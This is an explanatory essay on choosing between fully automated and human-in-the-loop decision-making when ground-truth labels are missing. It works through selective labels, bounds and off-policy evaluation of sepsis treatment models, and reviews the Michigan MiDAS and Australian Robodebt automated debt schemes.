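# Full delegation or human-in-the-loop: choosing a decision mode for AI when ground-truth labels are missing

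## Who decides, and what counts as a label

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) to make predictions that feed into decisions: which tax returns to audit, which loan applicants will repay, which patients are likely to get worse. An organisation that adopts such a system must also choose who decides. It can let the system act on its own predictions, which is full delegation, or keep people involved in each decision, which is usually called "human in the loop". People tend to argue about this choice on principle, in terms of accountability or dignity, but it is also an empirical question, because one arrangement may get more cases right than the other. Answering that question requires a set of past cases with known right answers, which many organisations don't have.

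For example, a city office that pays housing benefit to 10,000 households might have to choose which claims to investigate for overpayment. Under full delegation, a model scores every claim, and the office sends a letter to each household above a set score without an officer reading the file first.

The office could instead use a sequential mode, AI then human, in which the model narrows the 10,000 claims to 200 and officers read those and choose which to investigate. The order can also be human then AI. Officers pick out the claims that look odd to them, perhaps because of a neighbour's tip or a landlord who shares the tenant's surname, and the model checks those few against payroll and address records and decides which go forward. In the aggregated mode, an officer and the model rate the same claim without seeing each other's rating, and a rule the office fixed beforehand combines the two.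 One such rule is to investigate if both say yes, and another is to investigate if the average rating exceeds a set threshold.

### Where the four arrangements come from

Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh (2019), in *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, drew up this classification for managers. They compared human and AI decision-making on five factors:

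- specificity of the search space, or how precisely someone has to spell out what the options look like;
- interpretability, or whether anyone can follow how and why a decision came about;
- the number of alternatives;
- speed;
- replicability, or whether the same process gives the same result again.

In a University of Padua thesis, Carpanese goes through the article mode by mode and reports the conditions its three authors matched to each. Full delegation suits a narrow, well-specified search space with many alternatives, where speed is critical and accurate prediction matters more than an explanation. Their examples are dynamic pricing and fraud detection. The AI-then-human mode also suits a set of alternatives too large for people to go through alone. It is slower than full delegation and easier to interpret, but the officers never see the options the model filters out, a risk the benefits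 office should recognise. The human-then-AI mode fits a short list of options that each need a lot of data to evaluate. Its danger is that the model amplifies the officers' prejudices.

Aggregation lowers that danger, since neither party works from the other's output. One example is Deep Knowledge Ventures, a venture capital firm that effectively gave an algorithm called VITAL a seat on its board. VITAL analyzed the quantitative data, while the human members considered factors such as ethics and reputation. *Human-AI Ensembles* (Choudhary et al., 2023) describes a purer version, in which the human and the AI work on the same prediction task and a rule combines their answers by averaging or by quorum.

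The five factors do not include whether anyone knows the right answers. *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do* (Lubars and Tan, 2019) also omits this from its four factors for deciding what to delegate: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. The omission is easy to overlook because the advice assumes that somebody already knows the answers. A manager who prefers accuracy to interpretability must have some way to measure accuracy. Replicability is no substitute, since a model that wrongly flags the same claimant every month is replicable. Carpanese assigns fraud detection to full delegation because its objective can be accurately defined. But an office can define "money saved by stopping improper claims" precisely and still not know the figure for claims nobody opened.

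The sequential modes depend on the same missing knowledge. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey by Vaccaro and co-authors of more than a hundred studies of human-AI combinations. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two parties working alone, with losses where the AI was the stronger party and gains where it was not. An office deciding whether to have an officer check its model's output would therefore benefit from first knowing which of them is better at spotting overpayments, but it cannot find that out without correct answers to compare them against.

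### Two people "in the loop"

The phrase "human in the loop" covers two different jobs, labelling and deciding. In labelling, a clerk marks a few hundred old claims as proper or improper so that the model can learn from them. In active learning, the system selects the claims on which its predictions are least certain for the clerk to label. The clerk never handles a live case. In deciding, an officer sees a household's claim before the letter goes out and can stop it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a similar contrast between an annotator who labels training examples and a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation, to show how muddled the term has become.

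Computer scientists and legal scholars use "human in the loop" in opposite senses and can mean different people by it. Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, reserve the term for systems in which the AI controls the decision and people supply labels, corrections or background knowledge. Where a person decides and the AI assists, they write "AI-in-the-loop". Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, define the human in the loop as someone involved in an individual decision made together with an algorithm. They read European data protection law as also concerning the person present when the algorithm is in use, rather than when it is designed or trained.

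Papers differ even on what counts as full delegation. Natarajan and colleagues, like Shrestha and colleagues, list fraud detection as a task to automate, but they add that humans confirm what the AI flags. That confirmation step makes the process AI then human, not full delegation. Wilson and colleagues suggest a sensible test for claims that a system has a human in the loop, which is to ask whether the human takes part in training or in decisions and, if in decisions, what effect the human has and who has shown it. They also point out that nobody designs a training loop to provide oversight. Labelling last year's claims, for example, does not protect people from a wrong decision today.

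Baum and Laux further divide the people who take part in decisions into gates and switches. An officer is a gate if no letter goes out until they sign it, and a switch if letters go out after 48 hours unless they object. Baum and Laux count only the gate as a human in the loop and call the switch a human *on* the loop. The definition from Crootof and colleagues includes both, and it does not require the person to be good at the job. When the whole team is away for a week, an office with a gate sends no letters, but an office with a switch moves to full delegation without deciding to, because letters still go out with nobody there to object.

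The two jobs also merge over time, which matters a great deal for evidence. For example, an officer closes a live case, and the decision goes into an archive. A year later, a data team trains a new model on that archive. The officer has become an annotator without being told, and the team is now treating the closing of the case as a label that the claim was proper.

### What a label is, and how it goes missing

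A ground-truth label is the recorded correct answer for a case, which people can use to score a prediction. For the benefits office, it is whether the household was entitled to the money it received, not whether an officer had suspicions or anyone opened an investigation. Developers need some labels to fit the model and others, held back, to test it.

Sometimes a label is missing because nobody recorded the answer. For example, a telephone helpline refers callers to local charities but doesn't record whether each charity was the right one. This is the easiest kind of missing label to fix, at least for future calls, because the helpline can start calling people back to find out.

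A bank has a harder problem, because it learns whether an applicant repays only if it lends. Its archive may hold 50,000 loans with known outcomes but no outcomes for applicants it turned away. These are selective labels, outcomes that exist only for cases in which earlier decision-makers chose a particular action. The number of loans doesn't fill this gap, since they all went to applicants the bank approved.

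Treatment can make the true label impossible to learn. Suppose doctors immediately give antibiotics to a feverish newborn who may have a blood infection, and the baby recovers. No later test will reveal whether the baby would have recovered without the drugs. That is a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened under an action nobody took. A case like this is said to have label indeterminacy. The refused loan presents the same logical problem, but a bank can lend to a few doubtful applicants and see whether they repay, whereas no hospital will withhold antibiotics from sick newborns to learn what would happen.

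Other labels arrive late. If a model predicts which eleven-year-olds will finish school, the first labels come about seven years later, after the school has changed its teachers and exams. These labels are sound, but they only show how well the model would have done years earlier.

A proxy label is a recorded quantity that stands in for the outcome that matters. The benefits office, for example, has a complete record of which claims its officers chose to investigate. A model trained on that record learns to predict the officers' suspicions. If they tend to distrust the self-employed, the model will reproduce that tendency, and a test against the same record will score those predictions as correct. Proxies are probably the most dangerous of these labels, because a spreadsheet full of them has no blank cells to show that the real outcomes are missing.

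### Scoring ten claims

Suppose auditors have checked ten claims and established whether the office was overpaying on each. The model had given each claim a score between 0 and 1, its estimated probability of overpayment. The office flags any claim that scores above 0.5.

| Claim | Model's score | Overpaid? | Result at a cut-off of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes | correct flag |
| B | 0.8 | yes | correct flag |
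| C | 0.7 | no | false positive |
| D | 0.6 | yes | correct flag |
| E | 0.4 | no | correctly left alone |
| F | 0.3 | yes | false negative |
| G | 0.2 | no | correctly left alone |
| H | 0.2 | no | correctly left alone |
| I | 0.1 | no | correctly left alone |
| J | 0.1 | no | correctly left alone |

Claim C is a false positive because the household was entitled to the full amount but is investigated anyway. Claim F is a false negative, an overpayment that the model missed. The other eight results are right. The office can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the cut-off. At 0.25 it would catch F but also flag E, a second false positive. Statistics can't determine which error is worse, because that depends on what an investigation does to a household and what an overpayment costs the city.

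AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well the model ranks cases, whatever the cut-off. The curve plots the share of overpaid claims the model catches against the share of proper claims it wrongly flags as the cut-off is lowered. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen overpaid claim scores higher than a randomly chosen proper one. The table holds 4 overpaid and 6 proper claims, which makes 24 pairs. The overpaid claim scores higher in 21 of them (D scores below C, and F scores below both C and E), so the AUROC is 21/24, or 0.875. Random scoring would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

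The Brier score measures how accurate the probabilities themselves are. It is the average squared gap between each claim's score and the truth, which is 1 for overpaid and 0 for proper. Claim A adds only (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while C adds 0.7² = 0.49, because squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. The ten claims add up to 1.45, for a Brier score of 0.145. Lower is better. Giving every claim 0.4, the true share of overpaid claims, would result in a Brier score of 0.24.

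A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. The four flagged claims have an average score of 0.75, and three of the four were overpaid, which is an exact match. The other six average about 0.22, and one of the six was overpaid, or 0.17, which is close. Ten cases are only enough to illustrate the arithmetic; a real check needs hundreds at least. A model can rank claims well and still be poorly calibrated. Halving every score in the table leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.875, but the top four claims now average 0.375 even though three-quarters of them were overpaid, and the Brier score worsens to about 0.21.

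Calibration matters most to an office that wants to mix decision modes. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* reports an online fact-checking experiment in which the best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident. An office that copies this policy assumes that the AI is right in about nine out of ten cases it scores at 0.9, and it can check that assumption only with labels.

In practice, an office would lose some of these labels because it would investigate the four flagged claims and never open the other six. Three of the four flags still prove right, so the office can truthfully report a 75 per cent hit rate. But it no longer sees that the model missed claim F, so it can't count false negatives. AUROC on the four opened claims is 0.67, which doesn't show how well the model ranks all ten, and the outcomes of the other six can't be recovered from their scores. The office might fill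 the gaps with a proxy by counting every unopened claim as proper. Claim F would then count as a correct decision, and the model would get nine out of ten right instead of eight on the same predictions.

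## Why records without outcomes cannot train or test an autonomous system

The benefits office that opened four flagged claims had the right answers for those four, but many archives contain no right answers. If the same office had 10,000 old claims listing incomes, rents and household sizes, but no auditor had ever established whether the payments were correct, it couldn't use those files alone to train a model to send out letters on its own. A larger archive of such files or better software wouldn't help.

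### Two worlds with the same files

Statisticians write X for the recorded features of a case and Y for its outcome, which here is 1 for an overpaid claim and 0 for a proper one. P(X) describes how common each combination of features is. P(Y|X) is the chance of overpayment for a household with particular features, and a model needs it to decide anything. The files contain every household's X but no Y, so the office can use them to estimate P(X) very well but not P(Y|X).

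Of the 10,000 households, 3,000 have irregular earnings and 7,000 have a steady wage. In world one, the office overpaid every household with irregular earnings and nobody else. In world two, it missed a general pay rise, so it overpaid every household on a steady wage and nobody else. The files are identical in both worlds, so any training method produces the same model in both. If that model flags irregular earnings, it gets all 10,000 claims right in world one and all 10,000 wrong in world two. Any claim a model gets right in one world, it gets wrong in the other, so every possible model averages 50 per cent across the two worlds, the same as random guessing.

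Testing fails for the same reason. If a vendor gives the office a model, its accuracy might be 90 per cent or 10 per cent, and the office cannot tell which from its files. Even ten million files would only give a more precise figure for the share of households with irregular earnings. Statisticians say that P(Y|X) is not identified, meaning that different versions of it fit the data equally well.

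Both worlds are implausible. An experienced officer would guess that irregular earnings cause more errors, and would probably be right. But that knowledge comes from outside the files, from cases where somebody found out the answer. A language model trained on a lot of text about benefit fraud may also guess well, because its guesses also rely on outside knowledge, but the office can't tell how accurate they are until it checks some of its own claims.

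An office can test consistency without labels. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) had two language models sort insurance claims for which he had no answer key. Experts would have had to supply the key, and it would have depended on which experts he asked. He instead measured where each model's choices fell on a scale from random choice to always picking the option with the highest expected utility. Helzner points out that a fully consistent decision-maker can still disagree with the answer key, and a model that flags every irregular earner is equally consistent in both worlds.

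### Unusual does not mean wrong

Some methods, such as clustering, find real structure in unlabelled data. Clustering sorts claims into groups with similar features. To act on the groups, the office has to assume that overpaid and proper claims fall into different ones, and it has to know which group is which. In the example above, clustering could separate irregular earners from steady earners perfectly, and the office still wouldn't know which group to write to. If the assumption holds, a few checked claims from each group would show which is which, so even a few labels are much more useful than none.

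Anomaly detection scores each claim by how rare its features are, which depends only on P(X), while the office needs to know P(Y|X). Using rarity instead assumes that improper claims are rare and look different from proper ones. This is fairly plausible for a stolen credit card suddenly used in another country, but much less plausible for housing benefit. A household of nine with a disabled child and three part-time jobs may be the only one of its kind in the city and be entitled to every cent. The most common overpayment may go to someone who didn't report a raise and whose file looks like thousands of others. An anomaly detector flags the family of nine, and under full delegation they get a letter.

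### Learning what the staff did

Most archives also record the institution's decision, which Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) call D in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*. A past decision is only a proxy label for the outcome, so a model trained on it learns P(D|X), the probability that staff would investigate a claim with features X.

If the officers are right about 80 per cent of claims, a model that copies them perfectly will match every decision in the archive but be right only 80 per cent of the time. A model that is right about every claim will match only 80 per cent of the archived decisions, so a developer who goes by the test scores will reject it.

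Copying officers' decisions can remove some errors. If an officer is harsher on Fridays, or two officers treat the same file differently, the model averages over these inconsistencies and may do slightly better than a typical officer. But it keeps the errors that officers share, and it lacks any information they had that isn't on file. If an officer based a decision on a phone call to the landlord, the model has to predict that decision without any record of the call.

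Replacing D with another convenient column may not help. Liu and colleagues describe health-care programmes that use predicted costs to choose which patients get extra support. Costs are on file because hospitals bill for them. But someone who is very ill and can't get to a doctor costs little, so a cost model will rank that person as healthy.

### A thousand cases with 300 unknown outcomes

Many archives have outcomes for some cases, and these allow some conclusions about the rest. Suppose a court has records of 1,000 defendants. Judges released 700 of them before trial, and 105 of those failed, meaning they missed their court date or the police arrested them again. Judges held the other 300 in jail, so nobody knows whether those defendants would have failed if released. The court wants to know what the failure rate would be if it released everyone.

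If h is the unknown failure rate among the 300, the overall rate is 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × h, or 0.105 + 0.3h. Since h can be anything from 0 to 1, the records only provide bounds on the overall rate, the lowest and highest values that fit the data.

| Failure rate among the 300 held, if released | Failures among all 1,000 | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 105 | 10.5% |
| 15% | 150 | 15.0% |
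| 30% | 195 | 19.5% |
| 50% | 255 | 25.5% |
| 100% | 405 | 40.5% |

Of the 700 released defendants, 105 failed, a rate of 15 per cent. That rate is a correct estimate for the held defendants only if they resemble the released ones, and judges presumably try to hold the defendants who are more likely to fail.

The bounds are 30 percentage points apart, which is the share of cases without an outcome. Collecting more cases in the same proportions wouldn't narrow them. With a million defendants, they would still be 10.5 and 40.5 per cent. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, state more generally that without restrictions on how decision-makers selected the labelled cases, the missing outcomes can follow any pattern across the recorded features and still fit the data.

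The width of the bounds depends on the policy, though, and policies close to past practice are the easiest to evaluate from records. For example, a model that would release 650 of the 700, plus 50 of the 300, has only 50 unknown outcomes, so the bounds on its failures are 5 points apart.

Bounds can sometimes show which of two algorithms is more accurate. To compare a new algorithm with the current one, Liu and colleagues assume the worst case for the new one, that the current algorithm is right about every unlabelled case. Suppose the current algorithm makes 120 mistakes on the 700 labelled cases, the new one makes 60, and they disagree on 40 of the 300 unlabelled cases. At worst, the new algorithm is wrong about all 40, for a total of 100 mistakes, still fewer than the current algorithm's 120. The court then knows that the new algorithm is more accurate without learning any of the missing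 outcomes. If the two algorithms disagreed on 80 unlabelled cases, the new one could have as many as 140 mistakes, and the court couldn't tell from the records which was more accurate.

### What can narrow the bounds

The court needs either an assumption or new data to narrow the interval to a single number. The usual assumption is that outcomes are missing at random: among defendants with the same recorded features, those held would, if released, have failed at the same rate on average as those who were released. Suppose 600 of the defendants have no earlier convictions and 400 do. Judges released 500 defendants without convictions, of whom 50 failed, and 200 with convictions, of whom 55 failed. The assumption implies that 10 of the 100 held defendants without convictions would have failed, as would 55 of the 200 held defendants with convictions. Adding these to the 105 observed failures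 gives 170, or 17 per cent of all defendants.

Weighting the released defendants is another way to calculate the same total. Each released defendant without convictions counts as 600/500 = 1.2 people, and each one with convictions counts as 400/200 = 2. The weighted number of failures is 50 × 1.2 + 55 × 2 = 170.

Either way, the calculation needs released defendants who are comparable to each kind of detained defendant. This is the overlap condition, under which every kind of case has some chance of receiving the action that reveals its outcome. If judges detained all 40 defendants who had previously fled while on bail, the records contain no outcomes from comparable defendants, and those 40 add 4 points back to the width of the bounds.

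The missing-at-random assumption is plausible when judges decide almost entirely from the recorded features, for example by following a points table. It fails when they use information that isn't in the data, such as a defendant's demeanour (Liu, Raji and colleagues) or interviews, free text and documents (Liu, Molinari and Velez). If judges use such information well, the held defendants are riskier than released ones with the same recorded features, and 17 per cent is too low. The court can't check this from its records because the outcomes it would need are missing. Recording more features makes the assumption more plausible, but it also divides the defendants into smaller groups, and judges may have released nobody from some of them.

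Randomisation makes the assumption unnecessary. If the court draws 30 of the 300 held defendants by lot and releases them, and 9 fail, the estimated failure rate is 30 per cent for the whole 300 and 19.5 per cent overall. The sample is small, so the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 24 per cent, but this range narrows as the court releases more people by lot. The estimate is believable because a defendant's demeanour can't affect the draw. However, the court has to actually use the lottery and follow everyone up, and detention would have prevented the nine failures. Gentler versions include randomising the advice that a judge receives or opening a random sample of tax returns.

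Several raters can also judge the same unlabelled files, and under some conditions their pattern of agreement can be used to estimate how accurate each rater is. The estimate depends on the raters making errors independently, so that one rater's mistake on a file doesn't make another's more likely. This assumption is most believable when the raters work from different evidence. Two officers who trained together and read the same misleading document are likely to make the same mistake.

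### Sepsis: one outcome per patient, for one course of treatment

Even hospital records, which usually include whether a patient survived, show the outcome only for the treatment that the patient received. Sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, is the best-known test of whether an AI can learn better treatment from such records. Doctors treat it with fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing the blood vessels), but they disagree about how much of each to give and when.

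Komorowski, Celi and colleagues applied reinforcement learning, which searches for the sequence of actions with the highest total reward, in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2018). They divided 17,083 intensive-care admissions into four-hour steps and used clustering to sort patients' conditions into 750 states. At each step, the system, called the AI Clinician, could choose among 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. It gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. The researchers used the records to estimate how patients moved between states after each dose, then computed the best dose for every state.

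They tested the resulting policy on 79,073 admissions to 128 other hospitals. Its estimated value was 84.5, against 56.9 for the doctors. If these are simple averages of plus and minus 100, deaths would fall from about 22 per cent of patients to about 8. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician recommends. But no doctor in the data was following its recommendations, so the 84.5 is an estimate of what would have happened if they had.

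The estimate came from importance sampling, which resembles the weighting of released defendants. It gives extra weight to patients whose treatment matches the new policy. With a sequence of decisions, a patient's weight is a product:

weight = (p₁/q₁) × (p₂/q₂) × … × (p_T/q_T)

Here p is the chance that the new policy gives the recorded dose at a step, q is the chance that doctors give it, and T is the number of steps. If the policy recommends exactly one dose per state, each p is 1 or 0, and a single disagreement with the recorded dose makes the product zero. Suppose there are ten steps and the policy agrees with doctors half the time, independently at each step. The share of patients whose recorded doses match the policy at every step is then (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so an archive of 10,000 patients would contain about ten such patients.

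*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), whose co-authors included three of the AI Clinician's developers, measured how many patients' recorded treatment matched a learned sepsis policy at every step. Of 3,855 test patients, an average of 25 did. The estimate of the policy's performance therefore rested on about 25 patients with stays of 3.7 steps, or about 15 hours, compared with 13 steps for the average patient. Even a policy that always picked the doctors' most common dose matched only 167 patients.

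The same method can make treating nobody look like the best policy. Only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors match that policy, and doctors withhold both mostly from people who aren't very ill. Gottesman and colleagues found that never treating appeared to beat every other policy on one standard estimator. In the AI Clinician study, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the study's 500 models.

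*Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Jeter, Josef and colleagues, 2019) argued that this bias also makes the AI policy look better than it is, since the method barely evaluates it on hard cases where it departs from the doctors' decisions. *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) replied that the policy can't be benefiting in that way, because it gives more vasopressor than doctors do. This fairly answers the suspicion that the AI Clinician is effectively a no-treatment policy, but it doesn't make the 84.5 more reliable. The reply also concedes that where two policies differ, "little inference can be drawn" about which was right.

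Jeter and colleagues also rebuilt the system and found a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while their version recommended no treatment. This is weaker evidence because it comes from a single patient, and because their version used a different model, far fewer patients and one-hour time steps.

Very sick patients are a more general concern because overlap is worst for them. Nearly all of them receive aggressive treatment, and many die anyway, so every common dose gets a low estimated value. The records contain almost nothing about leaving such patients untreated. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for these patients, since an option with hardly any data can look better than options with known bad results.

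Komorowski and colleagues had tried to prevent this by limiting the AI Clinician to doses that doctors gave fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5 per cent of patients had received the recommended dose. This limit helps with a single decision, but much less with a sequence. If doctors give the recommended dose 5 per cent of the time at each step, only 1 patient in 400 receives it twice in a row.

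The finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendation is no more reliable. Gottesman and colleagues made the same kind of graph, plotting mortality against the gap between actual and recommended doses, for their own learned policy, a policy of random doses and a policy of no treatment. In all three cases, mortality was lowest where the actual dose matched the policy. Sicker patients get bigger doses and die more often, so a large gap mostly indicates a very sick patient.

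The missing-at-random assumption has a counterpart here too. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* discusses whether the AI has access to every variable that influenced the doctors' decisions. If a doctor raises the dose because a patient looks grey, nobody records the patient's appearance, and the patient dies, the higher dose will appear to have caused the death. The learned policy also depends on how developers summarise patients' data. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated their clustering from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first on only 26 per cent of treatment choices.

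### Sepsis research in 2026

The AI Clinician's developers wrote in 2019 that it was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device and needed testing on live patients. Newer systems still mostly depend on records. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) reports a language-model policy with an estimated value 0.214 higher than that of doctors (95 per cent interval 0.091 to 0.300). A second estimation method agrees, but it also uses records, which don't contain outcomes for treatments that nobody gave. *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) includes agreement with clinicians among its measures because its developers don't test on live patients. Agreement is a reasonable check for wild recommendations, but it brings back the problem of scoring a model against D.

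Expert opinion is another substitute. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) scores the choices doctors made with AI advice against experts' ratings of the possible treatments. These ratings are expert pseudo-labels, estimates used in place of unobserved outcomes. They can show whether advice moves doctors towards the treatments experts recommend, but those treatments may not be the ones that save patients.

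*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measures how much hospital records leave undetermined in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulation built from them. Only 2,238 of the simulation's 17,825 combinations of patient state and treatment occurred more than 20 times in the data, so it relies on an assumption about what happens after the others. By default, it treats a rare treatment as the average of the common ones, and choosing doses at random then gives a 78 per cent chance of survival, about the same as the doctors' policy. If every rare treatment is instead assumed to be fatal, the chance of survival falls to about 1 per cent for random dosing and 42 per cent for the doctors' policy.

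Alif and colleagues therefore report bounds, calculated as in the bail example. The width of a policy's bounds is the chance that the policy ever uses a rare treatment. This is 99 points for random dosing, 48 for the doctors, and zero for a policy that sticks to common treatments. Without further assumptions, the records are enough to show which policy is better in only 6.6 per cent of the comparisons that involve a policy using rare treatments. No policy is certain to beat the doctors, or even random dosing.

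Assuming that rare treatments are no better than the common ones they replace raises the share of settled comparisons to 46.3 per cent. But as Alif and colleagues note, a treatment isn't unsafe just because doctors rarely give it. The bounds also assume that the estimates for common treatments are exact. In a test on a simulator where the truth was known, about one in ten of the comparisons that seemed settled were wrong when the researchers had to estimate those figures from data.

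Randomised trials can help check benefits estimated from records. *ABC'S of AI* advises caution about OVISS, a reinforcement-learning study of when to start the drug vasopressin, because its estimated benefit is larger than trials suggest. In trials, patients on vasopressin-type drugs had 0.95 times the risk of death of other patients, with an interval of 0.87 to 1.04, which is compatible with a modest benefit or a slight harm. OVISS could still be right, because better timing might do more than the drug does on average.

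The VASSPR trial can test part of that idea. According to its *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, it randomly assigns hospitals to start vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches a lower or a higher threshold, both within usual practice. The trial will produce outcomes for early and late starts that don't depend on which patients doctors would have chosen, though it doesn't test an AI policy.

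Doctors have used the AI Clinician at the bedside only in small studies. Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2*, a registry listing, describes one with 64 participants in which senior intensive-care doctors evaluate the system in real time. FindATrial's *AI tool for personalized sepsis treatment recommendations* lists an observational study with an estimated 15 participants. Studies of this size can show whether doctors find the recommendations sensible, but they are far too small to detect a difference in deaths.

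## Automated fraud and debt decisions in Michigan and Australia

Benefit agencies in Michigan and Australia automated fraud and debt decisions without finding out how much people had earned in a particular week or fortnight. Employers often had that figure in their payroll records, so the agencies could often have obtained it, whereas a hospital can't find out how a patient would have done on a different dose. Together, the two agencies made unfounded findings of fraud or debt against more than half a million people.

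Both agencies' systems applied human-written rules rather than a learned model, so they needed no labels for training. The agencies still needed labels for testing, because a rule can be as wrong as a model.

### How Michigan's computer found fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) issue fraud findings. MiDAS decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In tens of thousands of cases, the agency fully delegated the decision to MiDAS, and no staff member reviewed the finding before it took effect.

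A common trigger was a mismatch in wages. People claimed unemployment benefits week by week, but the agency often had only an employer's total for the quarter, which it spread evenly over the weeks. Suppose a woman earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses her job and claims benefits for the other eight. The average is $500 a week, so she appears to have hidden wages in the eight weeks when she earned nothing.

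Fraud also requires intent, which wage records do not show, but the rule treated a gap between two numbers as evidence that someone had lied.

Claimants often got a poor explanation of why they were accused, and FOX 17 reported that state auditors wanted the agency to explain this more clearly. The agency later settled a federal lawsuit by committing to better practices. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) lists these practices, including sending findings by post as well as email, tying wages to particular weeks and not collecting money while an appeal was pending.

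Some innocent people faced fines of tens of thousands of dollars. Others lost part of their wages or their tax refunds, and the state eventually dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M*. Michigan Public's *State review* reported that the fund that received penalties and interest grew from a little over $3 million in 2011 to about $155 million in 2016. The system would have seemed to be working very well if judged by the money it brought in.

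### What the reviews counted

In 2016 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency rechecked 22,427 findings that MiDAS had made with no staff involvement, and 93 per cent of them were wrong. It then began reviewing about 28,000 findings made with some staff involvement. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 of those and reversed 6,872, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). It published the final totals that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

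| Review | Who made the finding | Findings reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| To May 2017 | computer with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| Final, August 2017 | computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Final, August 2017 | computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

These counts don't match, and the agency did not explain why in its statements. The early counts are consistent, since 22,427 plus about 28,000 is close to the "roughly 50,000 cases" the agency cited in May 2017. But the final review covered 62,784 cases, and people had already appealed another 4,955, for a total of 67,739. Some published figures are also for people rather than cases, and the final total of people was 49,910.

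The automated group grew by almost 18,000 cases between the two sets of figures, while the staff group shrank by more than 5,000. A changed definition probably explains part of this. In May the staff group included any case with "some level of staff involvement", but in August it included only cases that had gone to an investigator. A case that only a clerk had handled could have moved from the staff group to the automated group. Such moves wouldn't raise the total, so the agency must also have added cases.

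The 93 per cent figure covers only the first batch. If that batch is part of the final 40,195, the agency reversed about 75 per cent of the automated findings it reviewed later. The better figure for full delegation is therefore 85 per cent, the reversal rate across all 40,195 findings.

### Did the investigators help?

The agency reversed findings that had gone through an investigator about half as often as fully automated ones. It didn't assign cases to investigators at random, so the difference may come from the cases rather than the investigators' work. Suppose 40 per cent of findings are wrong when claimants have answered the agency's questions and 90 per cent are wrong when they haven't, no matter who decides. If claimants had answered in 92 per cent of the investigators' cases and 10 per cent of the computer's, the error rates would be exactly 44 and 85 per cent, even though the investigators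 had contributed nothing.

The comparison could also understate the investigators' contribution. The review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, so it excluded claimants whom investigators had cleared. The 44 per cent is the error rate among accusations that investigators let through, and nobody reported how many they stopped.

The "correct" answer in these reviews is also only a later judgment by the agency's own staff. The agency said that in most reversals, people had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended fraud. The reversal rates are therefore error rates for fraud findings, and the error rate for overpayments was probably much lower. Reviewers determined that there had been no overpayment in only 5 per cent of the staff-involved reversals up to May 2017.

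Another 72 per cent of those reversals involved findings based on averaged quarterly wages, a practice that the US Department of Labor had disallowed. The state agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied a weekly breakdown, which the agency often had trouble getting. The true answer in these cases is still unknown, because a reversal means that the agency couldn't prove fraud. A few of these people may well have committed it.

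Cases with staff involvement had fewer errors, though the figures don't show why, and they still included nearly 10,000 findings that the agency later withdrew. The averaged wages may explain these errors, because investigators often relied on the same wrong number as the computer, and rechecking a file doesn't help much when the file itself is wrong.

### Robodebt: dividing a year by 26

Australia made a similar mistake on a larger scale with a scheme known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to November 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, reported on the scheme in 2023. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the commission's overview.

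The Department of Human Services had for years compared what benefit recipients declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. Before Robodebt, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious mismatches a year. They contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle it, required the employer to supply more detailed pay records. This was a sequential mode, with a simple computer match followed by a human decision. Robodebt removed the officer from most cases, and by late 2016 the department was sending out 20,000 notices a week.

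By law, a person's benefit depended on their income in each fortnight. The tax office had only their total income for the period the employer had named, often the whole financial year. If a recipient didn't respond, couldn't explain the mismatch or agreed that the total was right, the system divided the total evenly among the fortnights in the period. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which the averaged income was too high for the benefit paid.

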